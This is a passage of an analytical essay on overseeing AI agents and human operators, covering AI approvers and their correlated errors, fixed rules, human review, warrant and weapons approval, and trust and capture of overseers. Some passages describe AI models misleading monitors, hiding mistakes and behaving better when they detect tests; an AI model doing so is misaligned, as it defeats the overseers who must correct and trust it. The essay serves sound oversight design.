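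Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Double reading might have caught some of the other extra cancers at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Because the trial used AI both to sort the mammograms and to mark suspicious areas, it does not show whether sorting alone would have worked as well.

The payments company could copy the design by having an AI system score each request, with one person reviewing most of them and two reviewing the riskiest. The company would save less than the hospitals if it now uses only one reviewer. Forgers would also try to get a low score, whereas tumours do not adapt to the software. A hospital eventually learns about many of its missed cancers, while a company may never discover it paid a forged invoice.

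### A different model

Buying the checker from a different company is the easiest way to try to reduce shared errors, but the benefit seems to be small. Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer raised the rate at which two models chose the same wrong answer by only about 2 to 7 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

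The best direct test is in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by a Claude model. A review by a fresh copy of that model and another by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by fresh copies. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. A cheaper outside model did no better than the Claude model reviewing its own work. Song could not verify all the records for the same-model reviews, and excluded one set whose origin was unclear.

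Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between the errors of frontier models and small open-weight models, with an average correlation of 0.07, but the small models were right only about 66% of the time. If a frontier model and a small one made errors at these rates on both harmful and harmless payments, and both had to approve, they would let through about 3.6% of harmful payments, compared with 4.8% for two frontier models with a correlation of 0.56. But the mixed pair would also refuse about 38% of harmless payments, too many for a payments department to accept, while the two frontier models would refuse 11%.

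Using a different type of AI as the second checker may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised decision models that score written work. The two kinds made correlated errors, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The paper covers only two decision models, so others may differ.

### Different information

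Simply hiding information from the checker has uncertain benefits. When Song withheld the original task instructions, the two weaker outside models did slightly better, but the strongest did not. Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

Giving the checker facts that the agent did not supply seems more useful. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's approver with artificial attacks. Anthropic then gave the approver more context, such as whether code was being sent to a public or private destination, and its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret. The approver had missed some of these before the change and now caught about half of them, so it had not merely learned the examples.

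An AI checker that compares a payment with the supplier's existing record might notice a changed account number, even if it runs on the same model as the agent. This comparison does not help with a forged invoice from a new supplier, because the company has no records for that supplier.

### Fixed rules outside the model

A fixed rule can stop an action even if the agent and its checker both approve it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the user's operating system enforces Codex's sandbox, which by default blocks network access and lets the agent write only in its workspace. A bank could reject any payment over $5,000 to an account not on an approved list. A persuasive invoice cannot change that limit, so the rule is unlikely to fail in the same cases as the model.

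A capable model may also deliberately mislead its monitor, for example by making a harmful request look routine. Rules help here too, because they do not depend on how the request looks.

Some of what products call rules still depends on the model. Anthropic has added "hard denies", categories such as leaking data that its approver should never approve, even at the user's request. This prevents the approver from interpreting consent too broadly, but it still has to recognise that an action falls into one of these categories. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, also block the most dangerous commands in their settings.

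Rules only cover what their designers anticipated. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that rules are necessary to stop an agent from taking actions it has no permission to take, but not sufficient for overall safety, because permitted actions can also do harm. For example, a forged $4,000 invoice in an approved supplier's name would comply with both the bank's payment limit and its list of approved suppliers.

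### A person for the remaining cases

Human review is most useful where a mistake would do serious harm and the other checks are weak. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each action by hand when he works on live systems, and a manager at Garner Health who does not let the approver clear emails or messages to other people.

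A company should have a person review disagreements between the agent and the AI checker, high-stakes cases such as every change to a supplier's bank details, and a random sample of the payments that the AI checker has approved. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss errors that the agent and the checker share, because those errors produce no disagreement.

Reviewing a random sample of approved payments can reveal errors that both checkers make, which don't show up as disagreements. Suppose 100 of 10,000 payment requests are harmful. If the AI checker misses 60 of them, a sample of 500 approved payments will contain about three harmful ones. If it misses only 8, the sample will probably contain none. At $40 a review, the sample costs $20,000, compared with $400,000 for reviewing all 10,000 requests.

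## Placing an overseer above the operator

Giving the second party a higher rank changes how disagreements end. When two equal approvers disagree about a payment, it does not go out, but a finance director can usually approve a payment that a clerk has rejected or block one that the clerk has approved.

An overseer from outside the organisation may have no rank within it. An external auditor, for example, is more independent than a director but cannot give orders to the company's clerks, and has only the powers that a law or contract provides.

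### What an overseer can do

| Power | Information needed | Time available | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Live access, or records the operator cannot alter | As long as the records last | Enough to tell normal work from unusual work |
| Question | Evidence to compare with the answer | Until the action, if the answer is to change it | Enough to notice a wrong or evasive answer |
| Refuse | The exact request and the evidence behind it | Until the action takes effect | Close to the operator's own, on the point at issue |
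| Halt | Signs of trouble, and what a stop would leave half done | Seconds or hours, depending on how fast harm builds up | How to stop safely |
| Report | A record that would convince somebody else | Usually days or weeks | The rules, and who has power to act |
| Punish | Who did what, and what they knew then | Months | Enough to separate bad judgement from bad luck |

An overseer often needs to know less to halt an agent than to refuse a particular action. A director who sees forty payments go to new accounts within an hour can freeze the agent without knowing which invoices are forged. Reporting is of little use unless the recipient can act on the report.

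An overseer can have a formal power and still be unable to use it. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's summary of a checklist from the EU's data protection supervisor, says that a reviewer needs authority, competence, independence, time and information. It warns about workplaces where reviewers must justify disagreeing with the system but not agreeing with it. Only the employer can make sure that staff are not penalised for using a stop button the supplier has built. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give their overseers training, authority and support.

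### The British double lock

British intelligence agencies need a warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to intercept somebody's phone calls. A minister decides first, and then a Judicial Commissioner, who must be a current or former senior judge, has to approve the decision. The commissioner can block the warrant despite not outranking the minister. According to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), this "double lock" covers the most intrusive powers.

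The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on whether the warrant is necessary for a purpose the Act allows, such as national security, and whether the intrusion is proportionate to its aim. Under the Act, commissioners must apply the principles of judicial review, the procedure by which courts examine whether a public body acted lawfully. In the weakest form of judicial review, the court considers only whether any reasonable minister could have made the decision. Critics of the bill feared that commissioners would go no further. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the commissioners, rejected that approach in 2018 guidance because it would not provide an independent safeguard.

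If a commissioner refuses, the minister gets written reasons and can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to reconsider. The minister cannot appeal further, so cannot keep trying different commissioners. In an urgent case the minister can issue the warrant alone, but a commissioner must review it within three working days, and it lapses if the commissioner refuses to approve it.

*Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025), from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), says that commissioners refused few applications in 2023, as in earlier years. It also records just under 360,000 authorisations that year across all powers, but this total can't be used to calculate a refusal rate because most of the authorisations concern communications data, such as who called whom, and do not go through the double lock.

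Few refusals could mean that agencies prepare their applications carefully because they know a judge will read them, or that judges defer to ministers on security. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024* supports the first explanation, since Sir Brian Leveson, the Commissioner, describes a "generally strong culture of compliance" among the authorities he oversees. In 2019 the judges did refuse several police applications to hack devices under thematic warrants, which cover a group of targets instead of one, and they sent others back with questions.

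The double lock is probably better at catching legal mistakes than factual ones. The minister and the judge both rely on the agency's application, so a false claim about a suspect could mislead both. IPCO also inspects how agencies use their powers, which may reveal such errors later. But an inspector who finds a bad warrant may have to criticise a judge from the same office. IPCO could measure how consistent the judges are by having a second judge decide a random sample of past applications without seeing the first decision.

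### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 applies oversight to whole weapons programmes. It covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once someone has activated them. U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon at each of two stages:

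| Stage | Who must approve | What they verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment"; the weapon stops or asks for input if it cannot keep to the intended time and area; test plans and a preliminary legal review exist |
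| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Realistic tests support the design; operators have training; somebody will monitor the weapon for changes that could make it fail; a full legal review is complete |

Approval lapses if the weapon changes substantially. New algorithms, targets or surroundings can take it outside what the officials approved, and it then needs both reviews again. A payments company should apply the same rule to an edited request, although the process for weapons runs over years.

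Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against incoming missiles. The military service or agency developing a weapon has to submit it for review, and can ask a working group whether a review is necessary. It therefore has a large say in whether the overseers see the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

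None of these officials approves individual shots. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must use judgement in assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without a human in the loop.

The reviews may also speed up development. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he thought the 2023 revision was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light", since a clear procedure tells them how to get approval. That is a legitimate purpose, but outsiders cannot tell how strict the officials are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes several months of largely unsuccessful attempts to get information about the reviews from the department.

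Congress has more access. Under laws described in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the department must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* covers notification of waivers and adds legal reviews to the reporting.

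### The directive in 2026

President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, and requires a review every year after that. The department does not appear to have published a new version by late October, so the stages above come from the 2023 text. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary a week after the order to object to a rapid rewrite. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, and that allies might then restrict American use of their bases. An annual review is sensible for technology that changes this quickly, as long as it can tighten the rules as well as loosen them.

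The memorandum also orders the department to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented coercive actions. A supplier that could switch off a weapon during a battle would endanger the soldiers using it, but a supplier's right to refuse certain uses in advance does not carry that danger. Without that right, the checks on those uses depend more heavily on government officials.

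Those officials need staff. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and that its working council had not met between late 2024 and August 2025. The auditors also surveyed ten officials who were building military AI systems. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and some may not be weapons that Directive 3000.09 covers. But the directive requires monitoring of the weapons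 it does cover, which takes staff.

### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships found the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo. It had lost contact with Moscow, its batteries were low, and the heat inside was making the crew ill. The crew did not know the charges were signals.

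Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then controlled his temper, consulted Vasily Arkhipov and the Communist Party's political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Arkhipov held the same naval rank as Savitsky but was chief of staff of the submarine brigade.

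In the popular version, a launch needed the agreement of all three men, and Arkhipov alone refused. Orlov described a consultation but no lone veto, and some other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky gave the order at all. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov himself placed the danger after the submarine had surfaced. American aircraft fired past it and dazzled the men on the bridge with searchlights, and Arkhipov said the captain could easily have taken this for an attack and dived.

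Arkhipov's authority is also unclear. Formal Soviet orders allowed the use of nuclear weapons only on instructions from Moscow, but some officers remembered being given looser spoken instructions before they sailed. He may have had a veto, or only the influence of a respected senior colleague. If he did restrain Savitsky, his position probably helped, because he could challenge the captain without being responsible for the submarine. But he had no better information than Savitsky, and another senior officer in the same heat might have urged the captain to fire.

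### The two designs compared

| | Two equal approvers | An overseer above or outside |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Mistakes in a single request, such as a wrong account number | Patterns across many requests, bad instructions, breaches of policy |
| Independence | Limited if both have the same employer and evidence | Greater from outside; a superior may want the action to go ahead |
| Deference to rank | Low, unless one approver is much more experienced | High, if juniors fear contradicting the overseer |
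| Speed | Every action waits for both | Fast if the overseer only monitors, slow if a busy senior must approve |
| Ease of collusion | Both must agree to cheat, which is easier for a fixed pair | The operator has to win over one person, who may already be sympathetic |
| Who answers for a mistake | Both, so each may blame the other | The overseer in principle, but often the most junior person involved |

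An organisation can combine dual authorisation with an overseer. Three officials must all approve an autonomous weapon, so they are each other's equals but oversee the military service that wants it. The payments company could have two clerks approve each large payment while the finance director looks for patterns across the week. The director would then do the work where rank is useful and leave the invoices to people who know the suppliers.

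### When rank helps and when it hurts

An overseer's higher rank helps most when the operator is under pressure to proceed. If a sales manager demands that a clerk pay a supplier tonight, the clerk can reply that only the finance director can release the money. The director has less to fear from the sales manager than the clerk does. Similarly, a judge who reviews a warrant does not have to complete the investigation and does not answer to a minister.

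The pressure can also reach the overseer. In September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo to speed up approvals of equipment for stopping hostile drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay. Soldiers without protection from drones are in danger, which is a good reason to discourage slow approvals. But if approvals need no signed explanation, refusing is harder for an official than approving, which is the imbalance DLA Piper describes. Requiring a signed explanation for either decision would remove the imbalance.

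Placing an overseer above the operator makes decisions less safe when the overseer knows less and can overrule the operator's refusal. The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. A booster seal failed the next day, and all seven astronauts died.

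In the payments example, suppose the director reviews the 575 requests that the clerk refused and can release any of them. The director knows the suppliers less well, so approves 40% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 10% of the harmless ones. If the two people's errors are independent, the director releases about 445 harmless payments and 32 harmful ones, raising the total number of harmful payments from 20 to 52. At $500 per wrongful refusal and $40 per review, letting the director release payments is worthwhile only if a harmful payment costs less than about $6,200 on average. A director who could refuse payments but not release them would never raise the number of harmful payments above 20, provided the clerk stayed as careful as before.

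Juniors may also follow a senior person they should challenge. In an experiment published in 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. The researchers stopped 21 of them on their way to give it. In a similar test in 1977, Rank and Jacobson used a drug the nurses knew and let them consult colleagues, and only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. Deference therefore seems to depend heavily on whether juniors know enough to object and have somebody to ask.

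Airlines have had the same problem with deference. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 serious accidents in which the crew's actions played a part. The captain had been flying in more than 80% of them, although captains and first officers normally share the flying about equally. When the captain flies, the first officer has to notice the errors and speak up. To reduce deference in the payments company, the clerks could record their verdicts before hearing the director's.

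### Green's case against human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, since they defer to bad advice and often override good advice. The policies then also do harm, because they make a flawed system look safe. An agency or its supplier can defend a doubtful algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. DLA Piper likewise warns that human review can become "an evidentiary label rather than a meaningful safeguard".

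Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review both before the agency adopts the system.

One reply is that people sometimes catch an algorithm's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. However, they had evidence beyond the score, including what the caller had told them, and many reviewers of AI systems have no such evidence. Green's remedy is also a kind of human oversight and can fail for the same reasons. For example, a review board with only three of its ten posts filled would not examine much evidence.

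These replies weaken Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but they leave his main proposal intact. An organisation that relies on an overseer to make a system acceptable should have to show that the overseer catches the system's errors. A payments company can measure its clerks' miss rate with planted invoices, and a government that plans to use an algorithm to decide on benefits can run a similar test before the system goes live. If the overseers fail, the government should not use the algorithm for those decisions.

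### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" in a paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure, even if they had little control, and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle an unfamiliar situation at short notice.

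In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little about driver complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in its test cars. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

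An overseer in such a position still bears some responsibility. Vasquez had a brake pedal and could have watched the road. If overseers never faced consequences, more of them would stop paying attention. But Uber chose to have one person watch a car that rarely needed help, a task people do badly, when it could have kept the second employee.

Responsibility should match what each person could control. A clerk who approves an obvious forgery without opening the invoice deserves blame. But if the company gives the same clerk 2,000 requests a day, most of the blame belongs to the manager who set that number. The company should write down in advance what each overseer can stop, how quickly, and on what evidence. Managers should answer for any harm outside those limits, even when the overseer approved the payment.

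## How overseers cause distrust

Employees who feel distrusted may put in less effort or hide their mistakes, so an overseer can know less than before the oversight began. Suppose a finance director starts inspecting one clerk's payments. The clerk concludes that the director suspects him and stops mentioning doubtful invoices, because each one could become evidence against him. The director hears about fewer problems, finds some that the clerk didn't mention, and takes his silence as a reason to inspect more.

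Suppose a team of clerks makes 100 mistakes a month and voluntarily reports 60. The director introduces an audit that finds a quarter of the unreported mistakes. If the clerks keep reporting 60, the director learns of 70. If they feel accused and report only 40, the audit finds 15 more and the director learns of 55, fewer than with no audit. The audit helps only if the clerks still report at least 47.

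The director may respond with a larger audit that finds half of the unreported mistakes. If reports then fall to 15, the director learns of about 58 mistakes, which is still fewer than at the start. The spiral has a limit, because with an audit that finds 80% of unreported mistakes, the director will learn of at least 80 even if the clerks report nothing. A light audit can therefore be worse than either a thorough one or none. Even with a thorough audit, the director loses some information when reports fall, because a clerk who reports a mistake can usually explain how it happened.

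### The hidden costs of control

The best-known evidence that control can backfire comes from a laboratory game in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006). One player, the worker, started with 120 points, and the other, the boss, started with none. The worker could transfer any number of points to the boss, who received double that number. A purely selfish worker would transfer nothing. Before the transfer, the boss could either leave the amount up to the worker or set a minimum. Workers said how much they would transfer in each case before they learned what the boss had chosen.

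The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the treatment:

| Minimum the boss could impose | Average transfer without it | Average transfer with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

The lowest minimum, 5, reduced bosses' expected earnings the most. A boss who imposed it could expect to earn about 24 points, compared with 50 for a boss who left the worker free. The highest minimum made little difference, because the extra points it forced selfish workers to give made up for most of what the others held back. Most bosses seem to have anticipated the loss from the lowest minimum, since only about a quarter imposed it.

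Most of the workers who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. In another treatment, the experimenters imposed the same minimum of 10 themselves, so it no longer showed what the boss thought of the worker. Workers transferred considerably more than when the boss had chosen to impose it, which supports this explanation.

Later experiments found a weaker effect. In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) repeated the treatments with the low and medium minimums four times, with 476 people in total. Workers again held back when the boss imposed a minimum, but usually not by enough to cancel the benefit of control. FORRT's catalogue of replications classes the outcome as mixed in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*.

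Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also asked people how motivated they would be in imagined workplaces, and the answers were as negative about control as in the original study. To find out why, they ran the game with another 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they chose. In this version, the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed its benefits. People may therefore exaggerate how much they would resent oversight when their choices don't affect their pay. A company that surveys its clerks before introducing a second approver should expect more opposition in the survey than in their work.

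These games test only part of the spiral. They show that some people give less when somebody chooses to control them, but the worker had no mistakes to hide and the boss could not tighten the rule afterwards. Transferring points also takes no skill or effort, unlike a clerk's work.

### When control pays

Whether a minimum transfer raises the total depends on how many people would otherwise transfer less than it requires. Suppose that in a game like this one, three of ten workers would transfer nothing and seven would transfer 30 points each. A minimum of 10 adds 30 points from the selfish three, but the total falls if the other seven each cut their transfers by more than about 4 points. If seven were selfish and three generous, the minimum would add 70 points, and the total would rise even if the generous three dropped to 10 each.

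The remedy also depends on why people hold back. *Legitimacy of control*, a 2011 paper by Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic, assumes that workers feel guilty if they give less than the boss expects. A boss who imposes a minimum reveals low expectations, so workers can give only the minimum without feeling guilty, even if the rule doesn't offend them. On this account, the director should explain that a mandatory check is the least the company expects, and say what good work looks like beyond it.

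Schnedler and Vadovic predicted that control would have lower hidden costs if people considered it legitimate, either because it did not single out one worker or because it protected something the boss already owned. Their experiments confirmed both predictions. This favours requiring a second approver for every payment above a certain amount, because the rule applies to all clerks and protects money the company already owns. Requiring approval only for the newest clerk may be justified by the clerk's inexperience, but the director will have to explain it.

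Monitoring may also do more harm when it comes from somebody the worker knows well. The economist Bruno Frey argued this in 1993, on the grounds that such monitoring breaks an unspoken agreement to trust each other. In 1995 Harry Barkema tested the idea with data on managers of Dutch firms. Closer monitoring went with longer hours among managers who answered to a parent company, but with shorter hours among those who answered personally to their chief executive. Hours are a crude measure of effort, and the executives may have kept a closer watch on managers they already considered lazy. Still, the result suggests that an outside overseer can sometimes ask questions that would sound insulting from a close colleague.

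Control is most likely to backfire when the overseer can measure only part of the work and depends on goodwill for the rest. The director can count how many invoices a clerk checks but cannot see whether the clerk noticed something odd and kept quiet. If the director cares only about the count, the clerk will keep the count up.

### Commissars in the Red Army

In 1918 the Bolsheviks needed former tsarist officers to command their new army but feared that the officers would change sides. They attached political commissars to the commanders, and an order was not valid until the commissar had countersigned it. Leon Trotsky, who ran the army, tried to keep this veto narrow. Under his rules of April 1918, a commissar who signed a military order vouched only that it had no counter-revolutionary motive. A commissar who thought the order unwise could report it to superiors but could not hold it up.

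From 1925 the army moved gradually towards giving commanders sole authority, as more of them were party members. The leadership then changed its mind four times in under six years:

| Date | Change | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| May 1937 | Commissars regain the power to countersign orders | Stalin's purge of the officer corps is starting |
| August 1940 | Commissars become deputies under the commander | The army has performed badly against Finland |
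| July 1941 | Commissars regain their power | Germany has invaded and Soviet armies are collapsing |
| October 1942 | Commissars lose it for the rest of the war | The battle of Stalingrad is under way |

The 1942 decree openly attributed the commissar system to distrust of commanders, many of whom had not believed in Soviet power during the civil war. It stated that commanders had since proved themselves, and that keeping the commissars could slow down the command of troops and put the commissars themselves in a false position.

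A disaster in Crimea that May had shown how dangerous this could be. Lev Mekhlis, the army's chief political officer, was there as the high command's representative. He constantly interfered with the front's commander, General Dmitri Kozlov, and sent Moscow complaints about him. When the Germans attacked, Mekhlis sent a telegram blaming Kozlov. Stalin replied that Mekhlis was behaving like an outside observer with no responsibility for the front. The Soviets lost more than 150,000 men in under two weeks. Mekhlis had far more power than an ordinary commissar, so his is an extreme case.

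Historians disagree about how the system affected officers in general. Roman Kolkowicz, in *The Soviet Military and the Communist Party* (1967), described a lasting conflict in which officers resented the party's interference in their profession. Timothy Colton, in *Commissars, Commanders, and Civilian Authority* (1979), argued that political officers mostly cooperated with commanders and shared their aims. If Colton is right, the commissars caused less resentment than their formal powers suggest, but they were also a weaker check.

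The effect on initiative is even harder to isolate. *When Titans Clashed* (1995), by David Glantz and Jonathan House, describes how the purge taught surviving officers that independent judgement could get them killed. The commissars regained their veto just as the purge began, so an officer who waited for instructions in 1939 may have feared arrest far more than the veto. The army fought better after the commissars lost their veto in October 1942, but it also had more experience and better equipment.

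The commissars also had a political purpose, and by that standard the system arguably succeeded. Tens of thousands of former tsarist officers served in the civil war. Some defected, but most stayed and the Bolsheviks won. No Soviet general ever overthrew the party. In 1941, when many units had lost contact with headquarters, the party still had commissars on the spot who could keep soldiers from surrendering. The commissars were not the only reason for this success, since the party also had the secret police and had threatened to arrest the families of officers who defected.

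A government that fears a coup more than a lost battle may sensibly accept slower and more timid commanders. The party's mistake was to keep bringing back the veto after its circumstances had changed. By 1937 it had trained and promoted most of its commanders itself, so by requiring a countersignature it treated loyal officers with a suspicion it had originally reserved for outsiders. After 1942 the party no longer had the veto, but it still monitored the army through political deputies and secret police informers.

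### Distrust as a general rule

Laux (2023) argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that organisations should build distrust into their rules. He draws on democratic theory. Voters do not need to know whether a minister is honest if elections, courts and limited terms protect them from a dishonest one. These protections make it reasonable to trust the minister. An honest minister need not take them personally, because they apply to whoever holds the office.

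Laux mainly wants to apply this distrust to the overseers. People may trust an AI system more when they hear that a human oversees it, and that trust is dangerous if the human is incompetent or has the wrong incentives. He proposes six principles, mainly for public institutions:

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Justification | Evidence that the overseers can do the job, preferably from experiments |
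| Periodical mandates | Rotation of auditors, so that they depend less on pleasing one developer |
| Collective decisions | Several people deciding together, in case one has bad motives |
| Limited competence of institutions | Limits on each overseer's powers, with comparable bodies to check one another |
| Justiciability and accountability | Ways for people to appeal, complain or claim damages when oversight fails |
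| Transparency | Public information about who oversees the system, how well, and with what help from AI |

The principles can conflict. An auditor who moves on every year has less time to learn how a complicated AI system works, so Laux suggests combining rotation with a minimum standard of skill. He expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives more reliably than their competence. For example, a group may correct its members' mistakes or amplify them.

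Laux also doubts that the EU's two-person rule for biometric identification improves competence much, because two people are too few to benefit from pooling their judgements. He would add a third. The payments example partly supports him. If the checkers' errors are independent, requiring two approvals out of two reduces harmful payments from 20 to 4 but nearly doubles wrongful refusals, while requiring two out of three results in fewer of both than a single checker would.

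The experiments on legitimate control suggest that people feel less insulted by a general rule, though Laux does not test this. Generality may not be enough, however. Commissars served throughout the army by 1937, yet the 1942 decree still had to include an apology for the distrust behind them. A rule seems more impersonal when it also binds the people who made it. Clerks have less reason to see a rule as an accusation if the finance director's own payments also need a second approver. But if the director exempts a few favourites, everyone else will reasonably conclude that the rule is directed at them.

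### When the operator is an AI

In the experiments, people's reactions were attributed to resentment and guilt, which an AI agent may not have. It may still react to signs of distrust, because language models learn from human writing, which includes many accounts of resentful employees. A company could test this by giving its payments agent the same invoices under two sets of instructions, telling it in one that the director routinely checks all payments and in the other that the director suspects it of hiding mistakes. If the agent flags fewer doubtful invoices under the second set, the wording of its instructions affects safety.

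An AI agent may also reveal less to its overseer for reasons other than resentment. If developers penalise a model only for the mistakes they notice, training can reward it for hiding mistakes as well as for avoiding them. Researchers have also found that advanced models can often tell when they are being tested, and that some behave better when they can tell.

Suppose an agent exceeds its instructions in 5% of tasks when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 80% of tests, the company will measure a rate of 1%, a fifth of the true figure. Running more tests of the same kind would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the underestimate.

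A fair explanation of the rules might reassure a distrustful clerk, but it would not make a test harder for an agent to recognise. The company should make its tests resemble ordinary work and compare the results with records of what the agent does in real use. It might also tell the agent that an overseer may review any of its actions. That could extend the good behaviour seen in tests to the rest of its work, but only while the agent cannot tell which actions the overseer will examine.

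The findings about humans do apply to the people who build and run the agent. Engineers often know about failures that appear in no log, and an overseer who treats every admitted failure as misconduct will hear about fewer of them. To address a similar problem in American aviation, NASA has run a reporting system for the aviation regulator since 1976. NASA removes the names from pilots' reports, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, unless they involve a crime or an accident. An AI company could offer its engineers similar terms for reporting an agent's mistakes, while still punishing anyone who deletes the records.

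## How overseers are captured

An overseer can be captured without a bribe, by getting along so well with the people under review that the oversight stops working. Suppose the owners of the payments company have an auditor check the department that runs the AI agent. The auditor is friendly and patient with the staff so that they will answer frankly. After a few years he shares their view that most of the agent's mistakes are understandable, and he leaves the awkward ones out of his report.

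### Four routes to capture

The most obvious way to capture an overseer is through payment. If the department chooses the auditor and pays the fee, it can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. An auditor who wants next year's contract therefore has a reason to be lenient, even without a bribe.

The hope of a future job can also make overseers lenient. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But an overseer might instead try to impress a future employer by being rigorous.

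An overseer may also depend on the department for information. If the department's staff have to explain how the AI agent works, the overseer has a reason not to annoy them and mostly sees what they choose to show.

The last route is a shared outlook. People who have the same training, work in the same building and eat lunch together tend to agree about which risks are normal. This kind of capture is the hardest to punish because the overseer believes nothing is wrong.

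### The price of silence

The economist Jean Tirole set out the standard model of bought silence in his 1986 article *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. The model has a principal (such as the owners of a company), an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent. This section calls Tirole's agent the manager to avoid confusion with the AI agent.

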